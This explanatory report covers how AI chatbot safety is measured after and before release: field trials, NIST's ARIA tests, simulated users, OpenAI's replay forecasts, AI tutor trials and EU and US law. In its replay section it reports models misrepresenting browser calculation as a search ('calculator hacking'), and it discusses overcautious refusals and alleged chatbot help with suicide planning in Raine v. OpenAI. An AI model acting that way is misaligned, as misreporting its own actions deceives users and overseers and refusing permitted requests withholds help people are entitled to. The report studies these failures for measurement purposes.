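People also change during a trial as they get used to the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of tools that advise a human decision-maker and found that only 51 dealt with this. They propose splitting the effect into parts. Suppose that in week eight of a trial, doctors who have never had a tool make the right decision 60% of the time, doctors who get it that week do so 70% of the time, and doctors who have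 had it all along do so 64% of the time. Then

$$\text{total effect } (+4) = \text{immediate effect } (+10) + \text{habituation effect } (-6)$$

If a trial reported only the 4 points, the developer might work on improving the tool's advice when the problem is that doctors have stopped checking it or started ignoring it. If doctors who had just lost access to the tool scored 55%, there would also be a "skilling effect" of −5, meaning that using the tool had made them worse at working alone.

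Wang and Baiocchi would measure all of this by giving some people the tool throughout, giving others nothing, and having the rest gain or lose it at randomly chosen times. Their method assumes a fixed algorithm that makes a single recommendation, so it doesn't carry over directly to a chatbot. But a chatbot trial lasting one afternoon would likewise measure little more than the immediate effect.

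Test participants often differ from the people evaluators want to study. Expert E wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. A developer with a waiting list can recruit more easily, although people who join a waiting list are probably more enthusiastic about AI than later customers. Expert B suggested using phased product launches, which reach real customers at different times and so lose little realism, but the release has already begun by then.

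Realistic tasks are hardest to design for misuse studies. Researchers have to limit what participants can attempt, and Expert A pointed out that even if a study finds no benefit from AI on one route to a harmful result, AI may still help with others. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how they perform. This is acceptable in a trial of ordinary use because customers have expectations too.

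### NIST's field tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried out field testing in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested applications with scripted prompts, red teams, and field testers who used a chatbot for an everyday purpose and stopped when they had what they needed.

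The tasks were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. A chatbot that had to discuss a TV series without spoilers stood in for one that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner stood in for harms from personalisation, such as bias, and a travel planner for confident false statements. Trained annotators and the testers themselves then rated the conversations. NIST (2025) gives example risk scores out of 10 for three of the applications, with higher scores meaning more risk:

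| Application | Scripted prompts | Red team | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed. But a different kind of test gave each application its worst score. A developer who had run only scripted prompts would have thought the travel planner was nearly faultless.

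The meal planner's 6.30 may be largely due to its script. All eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including requests to make them vegetarian, safe for someone with coeliac disease, and "the more raw, the better". Field testers chose their own meals, which were probably easier to plan.

The TV guide did worst with field testers. It got the lowest possible risk score on their question about spoilers but a much worse score on whether its information was helpful and complete, so spoilers were apparently not the reason. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a violation, so an overcautious chatbot can score badly. In a safety trial, researchers should report dangerous answers and unhelpful refusals separately, because a single overall score doesn't distinguish them.

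The pilot also showed how hard it is to judge conversations. Annotators made 964 risk assessments before calibration. They found a violation in 185 and none in 445, and couldn't tell in 111. The rest had no answer because of the annotator's answer to an earlier question. After calibration, they found violations in 49 of 267 judgements.

ARIA's field tests are closer to actual use than a benchmark is, but they don't track what testers do after the conversation. NIST asked testers how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, not whether they did. The tests also use substitute tasks, such as withholding TV spoilers instead of dangerous information. Developers train their models to withhold dangerous information, and few are likely to put as much effort into spoilers, so a model's failure to withhold spoilers may be weak evidence that it would reveal dangerous information.

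### Simulated users

Simulated users cost far less than real people and don't need to be recruited. But in Bean and colleagues' medical study, they did better than real users and varied far too little. Research from 2026 suggests that the problem extends beyond medicine.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, compared GPT-4.1 with 3,431 people in 12 studies that organisations had run for their own purposes. Participants saw a picture of a screen, such as a website, and chose where to click to complete a task. In 53% of tasks, the distribution of the model's clicks differed significantly from that of people's clicks. The match improved little when the researchers used a newer model that reasons before answering, gave the model different personas, or changed how random its answers were.

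The lack of a significant difference in the other 47% doesn't prove that the model matched people there. On the other hand, all three researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform runs studies with human participants, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Clicking on pictures may also be harder for a language model to imitate than chatting.

Simulated users seem to do best on familiar questions. Kuric and colleagues cite work by Sanders and colleagues in which simulated survey answers correlated closely with real ones when the models could infer them from past surveys, but the models failed on a new subject, support for the war in Ukraine. This is discouraging for safety testing, because developers most need a test when a product is new and nobody knows how people will react.

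A second problem is that a simulated user may act like a different person with each version of a product, which can distort comparisons between versions even if the simulated users are realistic on average. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to two health coaches. One coach uses technical language, so the model playing the man may begin to act like a serious athlete. With the other coach, it may act like someone who rarely exercises.

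In a real trial, randomisation prevents this. Let $A$ be the version of the chatbot, $L$ the details in the persona, $X$ everything about the user, and $Y$ the outcome. With simulated users, the average outcome is

$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \int E[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\; P(X \mid A=a, L)\, dX$$

The last term is the mix of users, which depends on $a$. In a randomised trial, it would be $P(X \mid L)$ for both versions.

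For example, suppose anxious users go to hospital 80% of the time and calm users 40%, whichever chatbot they use. If a chatbot's cautious tone makes the simulator play an anxious person in 60% of conversations, 64% of its simulated users will go to hospital. If a rival's relaxed tone makes the simulator play an anxious person in only 30%, 52% will go. The cautious chatbot appears to send 12 more people in every 100 to hospital, although neither chatbot affects whether a given user goes.

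Lin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested for this drift by asking simulated users about things that a conversation can't change, such as their race or whether they had already heard of the book being discussed. The answers often depended on which version of an assistant the simulated users had talked to. Adding general details to their personas, such as region and income, sometimes made the drift worse. Adding details related to the topic usually reduced it, but not for every model. In a test with films, the two smallest and oldest models drifted least. Lin and colleagues link drift to a model's ability to infer missing context, so better models may not reduce it.

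Developers can still use simulated users to look for failures. If a simulated patient gets a chatbot to recommend a fatal dose, that failure is real even if the patient is unrealistic. In the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, Expert L also suggested using AI agents to pilot a study before people take part. Neither use requires the simulator to estimate how often something will happen.

### Models that change every few weeks

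Developers may object that a trial takes months, by which time they will have replaced the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that studies like the one at Los Alamos, which had only ten participants, can take months to plan and run. Expert O noted that researchers can't rerun such a study on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they need new participants.

But much of that time goes into planning, and researchers can reuse the written protocol, the outcome, the rules for judging it, the software and the recruitment channels from one version to the next. They can also reuse some of the data, by replaying the first message of each recorded conversation to a new model, because the user wrote it before seeing any reply. They can't replay later messages, because those respond to the old model and don't show how the user would have answered a better question from the new one.

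Trial results for an old model don't apply to a new one, and the control group's results soon go out of date because the tools available to its members keep improving. Participants who have already seen the test cases can't serve as beginners again. A developer could instead keep a trial permanently open and randomly assign each new participant to the current version, the candidate version or neither. This would keep comparisons fair between people who joined in the same weeks, but it would still miss effects that take months to appear.

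The objection is also weaker for a specialised product than for a general chatbot. A symptom checker doesn't have to switch to a new model on the day it comes out. If a trial takes six weeks, the developer can keep using the version it has already tested until the trial ends.

Small tests of each new version can still rule out frequent harm. If the true risk of harm is $p$ per user, the chance of seeing no harm among $n$ independent users is $(1-p)^n$. The highest risk that remains reasonably compatible with seeing none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

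$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test with n users finds no harms, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. That limit is about 1% for 300 users and 0.1% for 3,000. If the test finds one harm, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

The calculation is easy to misuse. Ten sessions with one person are not ten independent tests, because that person may describe every problem in the same way. If researchers detect only half of the harms, the limit doubles. Pooling results from different versions can also mislead. If researchers test three versions with 300 users each and find no harm, the limit on the versions' average risk is about 0.33%, but the limit for the newest version is still 1%.

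The number of users must also count only people who could have come to harm. If 1 in 100 participants has an emergency, a trial of 3,000 people includes only 30 emergencies. Even if the chatbot handles all 30 safely, its failure rate in emergencies could still be as high as about 10%. Recruiting 300 people with urgent symptoms would lower that limit to about 1% with a tenth as many participants, if the chatbot again handled every case safely, though researchers would have to watch them much more closely.

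A small test can't show that a new version is as safe as the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in harm from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. Tests before release are too small to rule out very rare harms. Setting an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 on the rate of harm would take about 300,000 users with no harm among them, and the largest study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had just under 5,000 participants.

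## What can usage data show after release?

A popular chatbot may have 300,000 users within an hour of its release, as many as a trial would need to rule out a very rare harm. Its logs cover ordinary users in their real proportions, including people with very rare problems and people who have used the product for a year. But the logs record only what users typed and what the chatbot replied, so they don't show what happens after a user closes the app.

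### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of this kind. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The last column of the table applies OpenAI's percentages to that number.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
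|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added up. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

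OpenAI calls these estimates initial and warns that they may change materially, because small differences in measurement matter a lot when the thing measured is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are in danger. A detector finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. The estimated share is then 0.18%, when the true share is 0.10%. If the developer halves the rate of false alarms, the estimate falls to 0.13% with no change in the users.

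The figures also don't measure harm that ChatGPT causes, because many of the people who showed signs of distress while using it would have been in distress anyway. They don't give the number of people affected in a year either. With 1.2 million people showing suicidal signs each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they were always different people. OpenAI could narrow that range by following accounts over time.

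OpenAI doesn't seem to have published updated percentages. It did release its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

In the same announcement, OpenAI reported how an updated GPT-5 performed on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. It also estimated how much the model had improved in real traffic. A failure in the table is a response that did not fully comply with the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

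| Area | Failures on hard cases, old and new model | Fall on hard cases | Fall in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73%, 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23%, 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 3% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its tests around hard cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. For example, an 8% failure rate on these tests doesn't mean that 8% of distressed users get a bad answer.

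Selecting cases this way may also exaggerate the improvement. If the old model answers some prompts badly half the time by chance, a collection of its failures will include prompts it would often pass on a second attempt. And the collection can miss prompts that only the new model gets wrong.

For the traffic figures, OpenAI published how much the rates of poor responses fell, but not the rates. A 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If those rates applied to the 1.2 million people who show suicidal signs in a week, about 42,000 would still get a poor response in the first case and about 4,200 in the second. What counts as a poor response is also somewhat uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

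### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Developers can use conversations with a released model to predict how the next one will behave, by giving the new model the same conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They cut off each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had a different version write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers then graded real traffic from the released model the same way to check the predictions.

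They also tested whether hard cases could have predicted the same changes. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts, which is hardly better than chance. This is fairly strong evidence against using scores on hard cases to forecast behaviour in ordinary use, though such cases can still show what a model does in rare and dangerous situations.

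Replay's estimates of the rates themselves were rougher. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

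On average, replay did about as well as the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, mainly because many rates had barely changed. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay was closer in 8 of those. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them.

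Replay reuses later user messages that were written in reply to the old model, but this mattered less than expected. Most of the largest errors came from imperfect copies of the technical environment, such as search tools that behaved differently. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. But all these models belonged to one series, and a model with quite new abilities might change what people ask for.

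The graders are a weakness too. The same graders scored both the predictions and the real traffic, so a harm they consistently overlook would not show up as an error. They also judged only the last reply, so they could miss a harm that builds up over fifty replies that each look reasonable.

Models rarely recognise replay as a test, which gives it one advantage over most other tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all items in some traditional tests.

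To protect privacy, the researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details, and the researchers published only totals and statistical comparisons. They also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and "temporary chats", a ChatGPT mode for conversations people don't want to keep. These exclusions could bias the results, because someone with a shameful or frightening problem may be more likely than most to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission.

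Removing identifiers protects users' privacy, but it also makes the data less useful for studying long-term use. Researchers have to link one person's conversations to count users in distress or to notice that someone has become more isolated over six months.

Outside auditors can't use private logs, but they can replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection volunteered by users. Its predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used recent private data. That may be accurate enough to tell which of two models is worse. But volunteers probably share fewer sensitive conversations, and people use chatbots differently now than when many of these were recorded.

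Replay, like a trial, can miss rare harms, though it can detect rarer ones than a trial can. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times in every billion messages.

### What happened next

Replaying a conversation can't show what the user would do next, because no user ever read the new reply. Ordinary logs record the user's next message, if there is one, but not whether the user phoned a crisis line or stopped taking a medicine. In Bean and colleagues' study, more right answers were lost between the chatbot's suggestions and the users' final answers than before the suggestions, and logs alone would have missed most of that later loss.

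Researchers can fill this gap by following up with users, as in a trial. Schools already have an equivalent in test results, which they collect whether or not pupils use educational software. Such software is therefore a good place to see what people do with usage data when they also have data on outcomes.

### The 5 percent problem

Comparing people who used a product as recommended with everyone else can make the product look beneficial when it isn't. In the Coronary Drug Project, patients who took their placebo as prescribed died less often than those who didn't.

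Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, published in Education Next, describes a gap between intended and actual use in education. In 2022 researchers at Khan Academy, a website for practising maths, reported that pupils who used it for the recommended 30 minutes or more a week had gained 0.26 standard deviations, equivalent to several months of extra schooling. Only 4.7% of pupils used it that much. Studies of three rival products reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, again for pupils who used them as recommended, and Holt says the share who did so was similarly low.

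If the software caused the whole 0.26 gain and nobody else benefited, the average gain across all pupils would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.01 standard deviations. That alone would explain why national maths results haven't visibly improved. But some or all of the 0.26 may have other causes. Pupils who are keen on maths probably practise more and would have learned more anyway. Some teachers build the software into their lessons, and those teachers may be better in other ways. A Harvard study of a rival program, DreamBox, found that differences in use depended more on teachers and schools than on pupils' preferences, so adjusting for pupils' motivation wouldn't be enough.

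### An AI tutor in 18 schools

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) instead randomised access to Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, by grade in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The chosen grades were to use it during the daily remedial maths sessions that pupils below grade level already attended. The other grades carried on as before, in most schools with other maths software. Khanmigo responds with hints and questions rather than answers.

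In the second year, pupils in the chosen grades gained 0.084 standard deviations more than the others (standard error 0.041). The first-year effect was 0.020, which could easily be due to chance.

Khanmigo may have contributed little to this gain. Of 563 pupils with usage records in the second year, 96% messaged it at least once. But the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. The gain per hour of practice was also close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI.

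In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a larger figure from the same trial, 0.14 standard deviations. Pupils in the chosen grades spent on average 61% of their terms that year in remedial sessions, and Oreopoulos and Low divided the effect on everyone, 0.084, by 0.61 to get about 0.14. Khan incorrectly says the researchers got the figure by isolating the pupils who stayed in the sessions all year.

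The difference matters because pupils leave the sessions when their scores are good enough. If the programme works, the pupils it helps most leave, and those who stay are increasingly the ones it didn't help. Oreopoulos and Low saw signs of this. Across the whole trial, pupils in the chosen grades started a term 0.044 standard deviations behind the others, a gap compatible with chance. Among pupils still in the sessions, the gap was 0.088, which is too large to put down to chance. Restricting the analysis to those pupils barely changed the overall estimate in this trial, but the bias runs in the opposite direction from the Coronary Drug Project, so an analyst can't assume that comparing adherent users always makes the product look better than it is.

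The 0.14 figure depends on the assumption that the programme raises a pupil's score only while the pupil attends. If pupils who left kept some of their gains, they account for part of the 0.084, and 0.14 is too high for those who were attending.

Dividing an effect by usage in this way can also give implausible results. When Oreopoulos and Low did this for the tutor, they got 0.04 standard deviations for each weekly chat, which is a lot for one short conversation. The calculation attributes the whole effect to the chats, even though the programme also gave pupils about half an hour of extra maths practice on the platform each week.

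Researchers have to randomise access to the tutor to learn what it adds. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* randomised access to AI help among more than 6,000 pupils in the same district, who all used the same practice software. Pupils with AI attempted fewer questions but were more accurate on those they reached. However, the pupils who reach question 20 with AI may differ from those who reach it without AI, which could bias the comparison of accuracy. A test that everyone takes avoids this problem. Oreopoulos and Low, describing what appears to be the same experiment, call the gains on a test a week later positive but small and imprecise.

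### Randomising a nudge

Developers usually can't randomise whether people follow instructions, but they can randomise something that makes following them more likely. This could be a warning, a default setting, a safeguard or the date on which people get access. They can then divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in adherence:

$$\text{effect of following the instruction} = \frac{\text{difference in outcomes}}{\text{difference in adherence}}$$

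This is the calculation behind the complier average causal effect, except that both groups have the product.

Suppose a health system offers its patients a symptom chatbot that tells them to phone a nurse when their symptoms sound urgent. Of 80,000 users who get this message, a random half also get a button that dials the number. The health system's records show which patients reach hospital too late.

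| | No button | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Users with urgent symptoms | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Phoned the nurse | 12,000 (30%) | 18,000 (45%) |
| Reached hospital too late | 1,200 (3.00%) | 1,020 (2.55%) |

The button reduced late arrivals by 0.45 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68) and raised the share of people who phoned the nurse by 15 points. For people who phoned because of the button, phoning lowered the risk of arriving late by 3.0 points (0.45 ÷ 0.15, with an interval of 1.5 to 4.5). In total, 6,000 more people phoned and 180 fewer arrived late.

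Without the experiment, the logs would have given a different estimate of the benefit. If 240 of the 12,000 callers in the group with no button arrived late (2.0%), and so did 960 of the 28,000 others in that group (3.4%), the naive estimate would be 1.4 percentage points, less than half the effect on the people whom the button persuaded. The same difference could appear if the nurse helped nobody and callers were in less danger to begin with.

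The division depends on the assumption that the button affects late arrivals only by getting people to phone the nurse. It might also alarm some people into going straight to hospital. If that accounted for 60 of the 180 avoided late arrivals, the extra calls prevented only 120, and the effect of phoning was 2.0 points rather than 3.0. The outcome data would be the same in both cases. A developer can make the assumption more plausible by choosing a nudge that makes calling easier without adding a new medical warning. The calculation also assumes that the button doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have phoned, and it gives no information about the 22,000 people who saw the button and didn't phone.

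The 0.45 does not depend on either assumption. It is the effect of adding the button, so a developer deciding whether to keep the button needs no other estimate.

A nudge must also change behaviour by a reasonable amount. If the button had raised calls by only 1 percentage point, dividing by 0.01 would have turned a margin of error of 0.23 points into one of 23 points. Weak nudges seem to be common. In January 2026 Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default, and Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils messaged it. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which human tutors encouraged young children to use an AI reading platform. The encouragement added only 1 to 4 minutes of use a week, and achievement did not improve. Any improvement might have come from an adult's attention rather than from the software.

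Stronger support can have a larger effect. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 Indian schools that all had access to Khan Academy, and tested whether help in organising its use would raise learning. Khan gives the effect in India as 0.45 standard deviations, several times the effect in Tennessee. This supports Holt's view that the amount of use is a large part of the problem, although the Indian schools differed from those in Tennessee in many other ways.

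The phased launches that practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues can also serve as an experiment. Many developers already release products in stages, so they would only need to pick the first users at random. If enthusiasts or paying customers get access first, they aren't comparable with the users who get it later. The comparison ends when the second group gets access, which makes slow harms hard to detect. Earlier exposure can also distort the result. In Tennessee, pupils moved between grades, and a quarter of the second-year control group had used the programme the year before. Any lasting benefit would have made the second-year effect look smaller than it was.

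Without a randomised trial, statisticians can try to imitate one using existing records. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (Noma, 2026) explains how to do this with the same kind of weighting that corrects per-protocol analyses of trials. But chat logs often lack the data required for this weighting, such as whether a user has a doctor or how ill they are.

### Learning from people who come to harm

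By the time anyone finds a harm in a released product's usage logs, some users have already suffered it. Unlike participants in a trial, users usually have no consent form, follow-up call or rules for stopping early.

Developers also find only the harms they look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when ChatGPT was drawing some people into delusions. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company didn't see how widespread the problem was.

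The article reports that after a study of heavy users, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea was not adopted until months later, after reports of severe effects. Both sides had reasonable arguments, and a randomised test of the reminder could have settled much of the dispute. Showing it to half of the people in long sessions would have revealed within weeks whether it shortened those sessions, and researchers could have surveyed people about how they felt afterwards.

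Such experiments are hard to justify when the developer has good reason to think that a safeguard works, because half of the users go without it. They are easier to justify when experts disagree, or when the choice is between two versions of a warning. If a safeguard can't reach everyone at once for technical reasons, choosing the order at random doesn't add to the users' overall delay.

Detecting distress also raises the question of how to respond. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group reviewing disturbing ChatGPT messages couldn't keep up. For teenagers, OpenAI sends alerts to parents who have linked their accounts, but Chakarian reported in October 2026 that the suicide safeguards had failed to alert parents. Two months earlier, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*, Common Sense Media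 had asked how often the system fails to send an alert, how long alerts take to arrive and how many families have linked accounts. It also asked how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

Missed alerts are the hardest to count because a log of alerts contains only the ones that went out. To estimate how many were missed, reviewers have to read a random sample of the conversations the system did not flag. If 0.15% of users show suicidal signs in a given week and the system detects half of them, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 1,300 unflagged users to find one person it missed. Nearly all of the others would lose some privacy without benefiting from the review.

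## What does the law require when users ignore instructions?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must assess the risks of both intended use and the misuse it can reasonably expect. In July 2026 the EU postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. The US has no equivalent statute for AI in general. Courts there mostly rule after someone has been harmed, and none seems to have decided whether a chatbot's maker can escape liability because the user broke the terms of use.

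### Two measures in the AI Act

Article 3 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, according to the instructions, advertising and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Because advertising helps define the intended purpose, a company that promotes a chatbot as a substitute for a doctor would struggle to undo the claim with a disclaimer.

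The law firm White & Case (2025) complains that the definition of misuse doesn't specify whose intention matters. The definition of intended purpose seems to settle this, since it names the provider. It is harder to tell how common a misuse must be before a provider should foresee it, because the Act sets no threshold, such as one user in a hundred or one in a million.

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks of intended use, evaluate the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and later add any that emerge from data on the released product. The provider must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and give the deploying firm information and, where appropriate, training. The FDA gives medical device makers much the same order of priorities.

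The testing duty in the same article is narrower. Tests must show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using measures and thresholds suited to that purpose. A provider could therefore test a hiring tool only with recruiters who review every ranking, and give a written estimate for recruiters who accept rankings without reading them. Such estimates can easily be wrong. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, the models' benchmark scores were a poor guide to how well people would do when using the models.

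Article 60 allows providers to test many high-risk systems on real people before release. They need the participants' informed consent and a plan that the authorities have approved. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. This is easy for a hiring tool, because an employer can reconsider a rejected candidate. If a symptom chatbot counted as an emergency triage system, one of the Act's high-risk uses, its users could disregard bad advice but couldn't always reverse the result of following it. The safety calls in the home trial described earlier would help meet this condition.

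Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance after release, throughout its lifetime. The data may come from the firms that deploy the system or from other sources. The article doesn't specifically require providers to find out what people did after they stopped using the system, which is what chat logs provide the least information about.

### Which duties apply now

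The EU changed the timetable through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems among the regulation's eight main changes. The regulation also adds bans on certain sexual images, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The table combines these changes with dates from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

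| Rule | Use it mainly concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models | Worst-case use | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | All use | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Harmful use, whatever the stated purpose | 2 December 2026 |
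| Risk assessment for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2027 |
| Risk assessment for high-risk AI in regulated products | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | 2028 |

The law therefore began requiring tests for worst-case use more than two years before it will require any assessment of ordinary carelessness. The monitoring duty in Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before the same dates.

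### Models without a single purpose

A general-purpose model can write a poem or rank job applicants, so its developer can't assess it against one intended purpose. The Act therefore regulates the model separately from the systems people build with it. Every developer must document its model, including the acceptable-use policy, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must also evaluate it, try to make it misbehave, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents, whatever the model's stated purpose.

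But for a finished product, such as a chatbot, intended purpose is still decisive. The duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, and most of those are classified as high-risk because of their intended purpose. A provider that rules out every high-risk use may therefore never have to assess what happens when people ignore the exclusion. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding such uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

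The responsibility may then pass to the customer. CEE Legal Matters gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft bans the use of its assistant, Copilot, for screening CVs, but someone at a firm uses it for that anyway. The firm has changed the system's purpose, so it could become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. It would then have to assess a model that it didn't train and can't inspect. Microsoft would be in a much better position to measure how often customers do this, but would have less reason to.

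### Foreseeable misuse in American law

In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker must take reasonable care to limit the injuries people suffer in a collision. General Motors had made a similar argument about intended use, claiming it had no such duty because nobody intends a car to crash. The court reasoned that crashes are a foreseeable result of using a car on the road, even though they are not its purpose. Most American courts came to accept this reasoning, and the NHTSA applied similar reasoning to inattentive drivers using Autopilot.

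Courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the harm. California courts use both tests. Even with a warning, a dangerous design may still be defective if the maker could reasonably have removed the danger.

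The duty has limits. In *Venezia v. Miller Brewing* (1980), a child threw a discarded beer bottle at a telephone pole, and flying glass injured a boy's eye. A federal appeals court held that the maker didn't have to design bottles to withstand this, even though people can easily imagine a child throwing one. The limit depends on what the product is ordinarily for and what its maker can reasonably do about the danger, as well as on what the maker can imagine.

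California's standard jury instructions require a manufacturer that blames misuse for the whole harm to prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable. If the misuse was foreseeable but careless, the jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that the chatbot helped him plan his death and offered to help write a suicide note, according to Carrier Management (2025). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them because the company put engagement first, Fortune (2025) reported. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*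 (2026) explains that the family also argues ChatGPT was a defective product because it wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Its November 2025 reply attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted by TechSpot. It argued that he had broken terms that prohibit asking for advice about suicide, and cited another that tells users not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of truth. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quoted his chats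 selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

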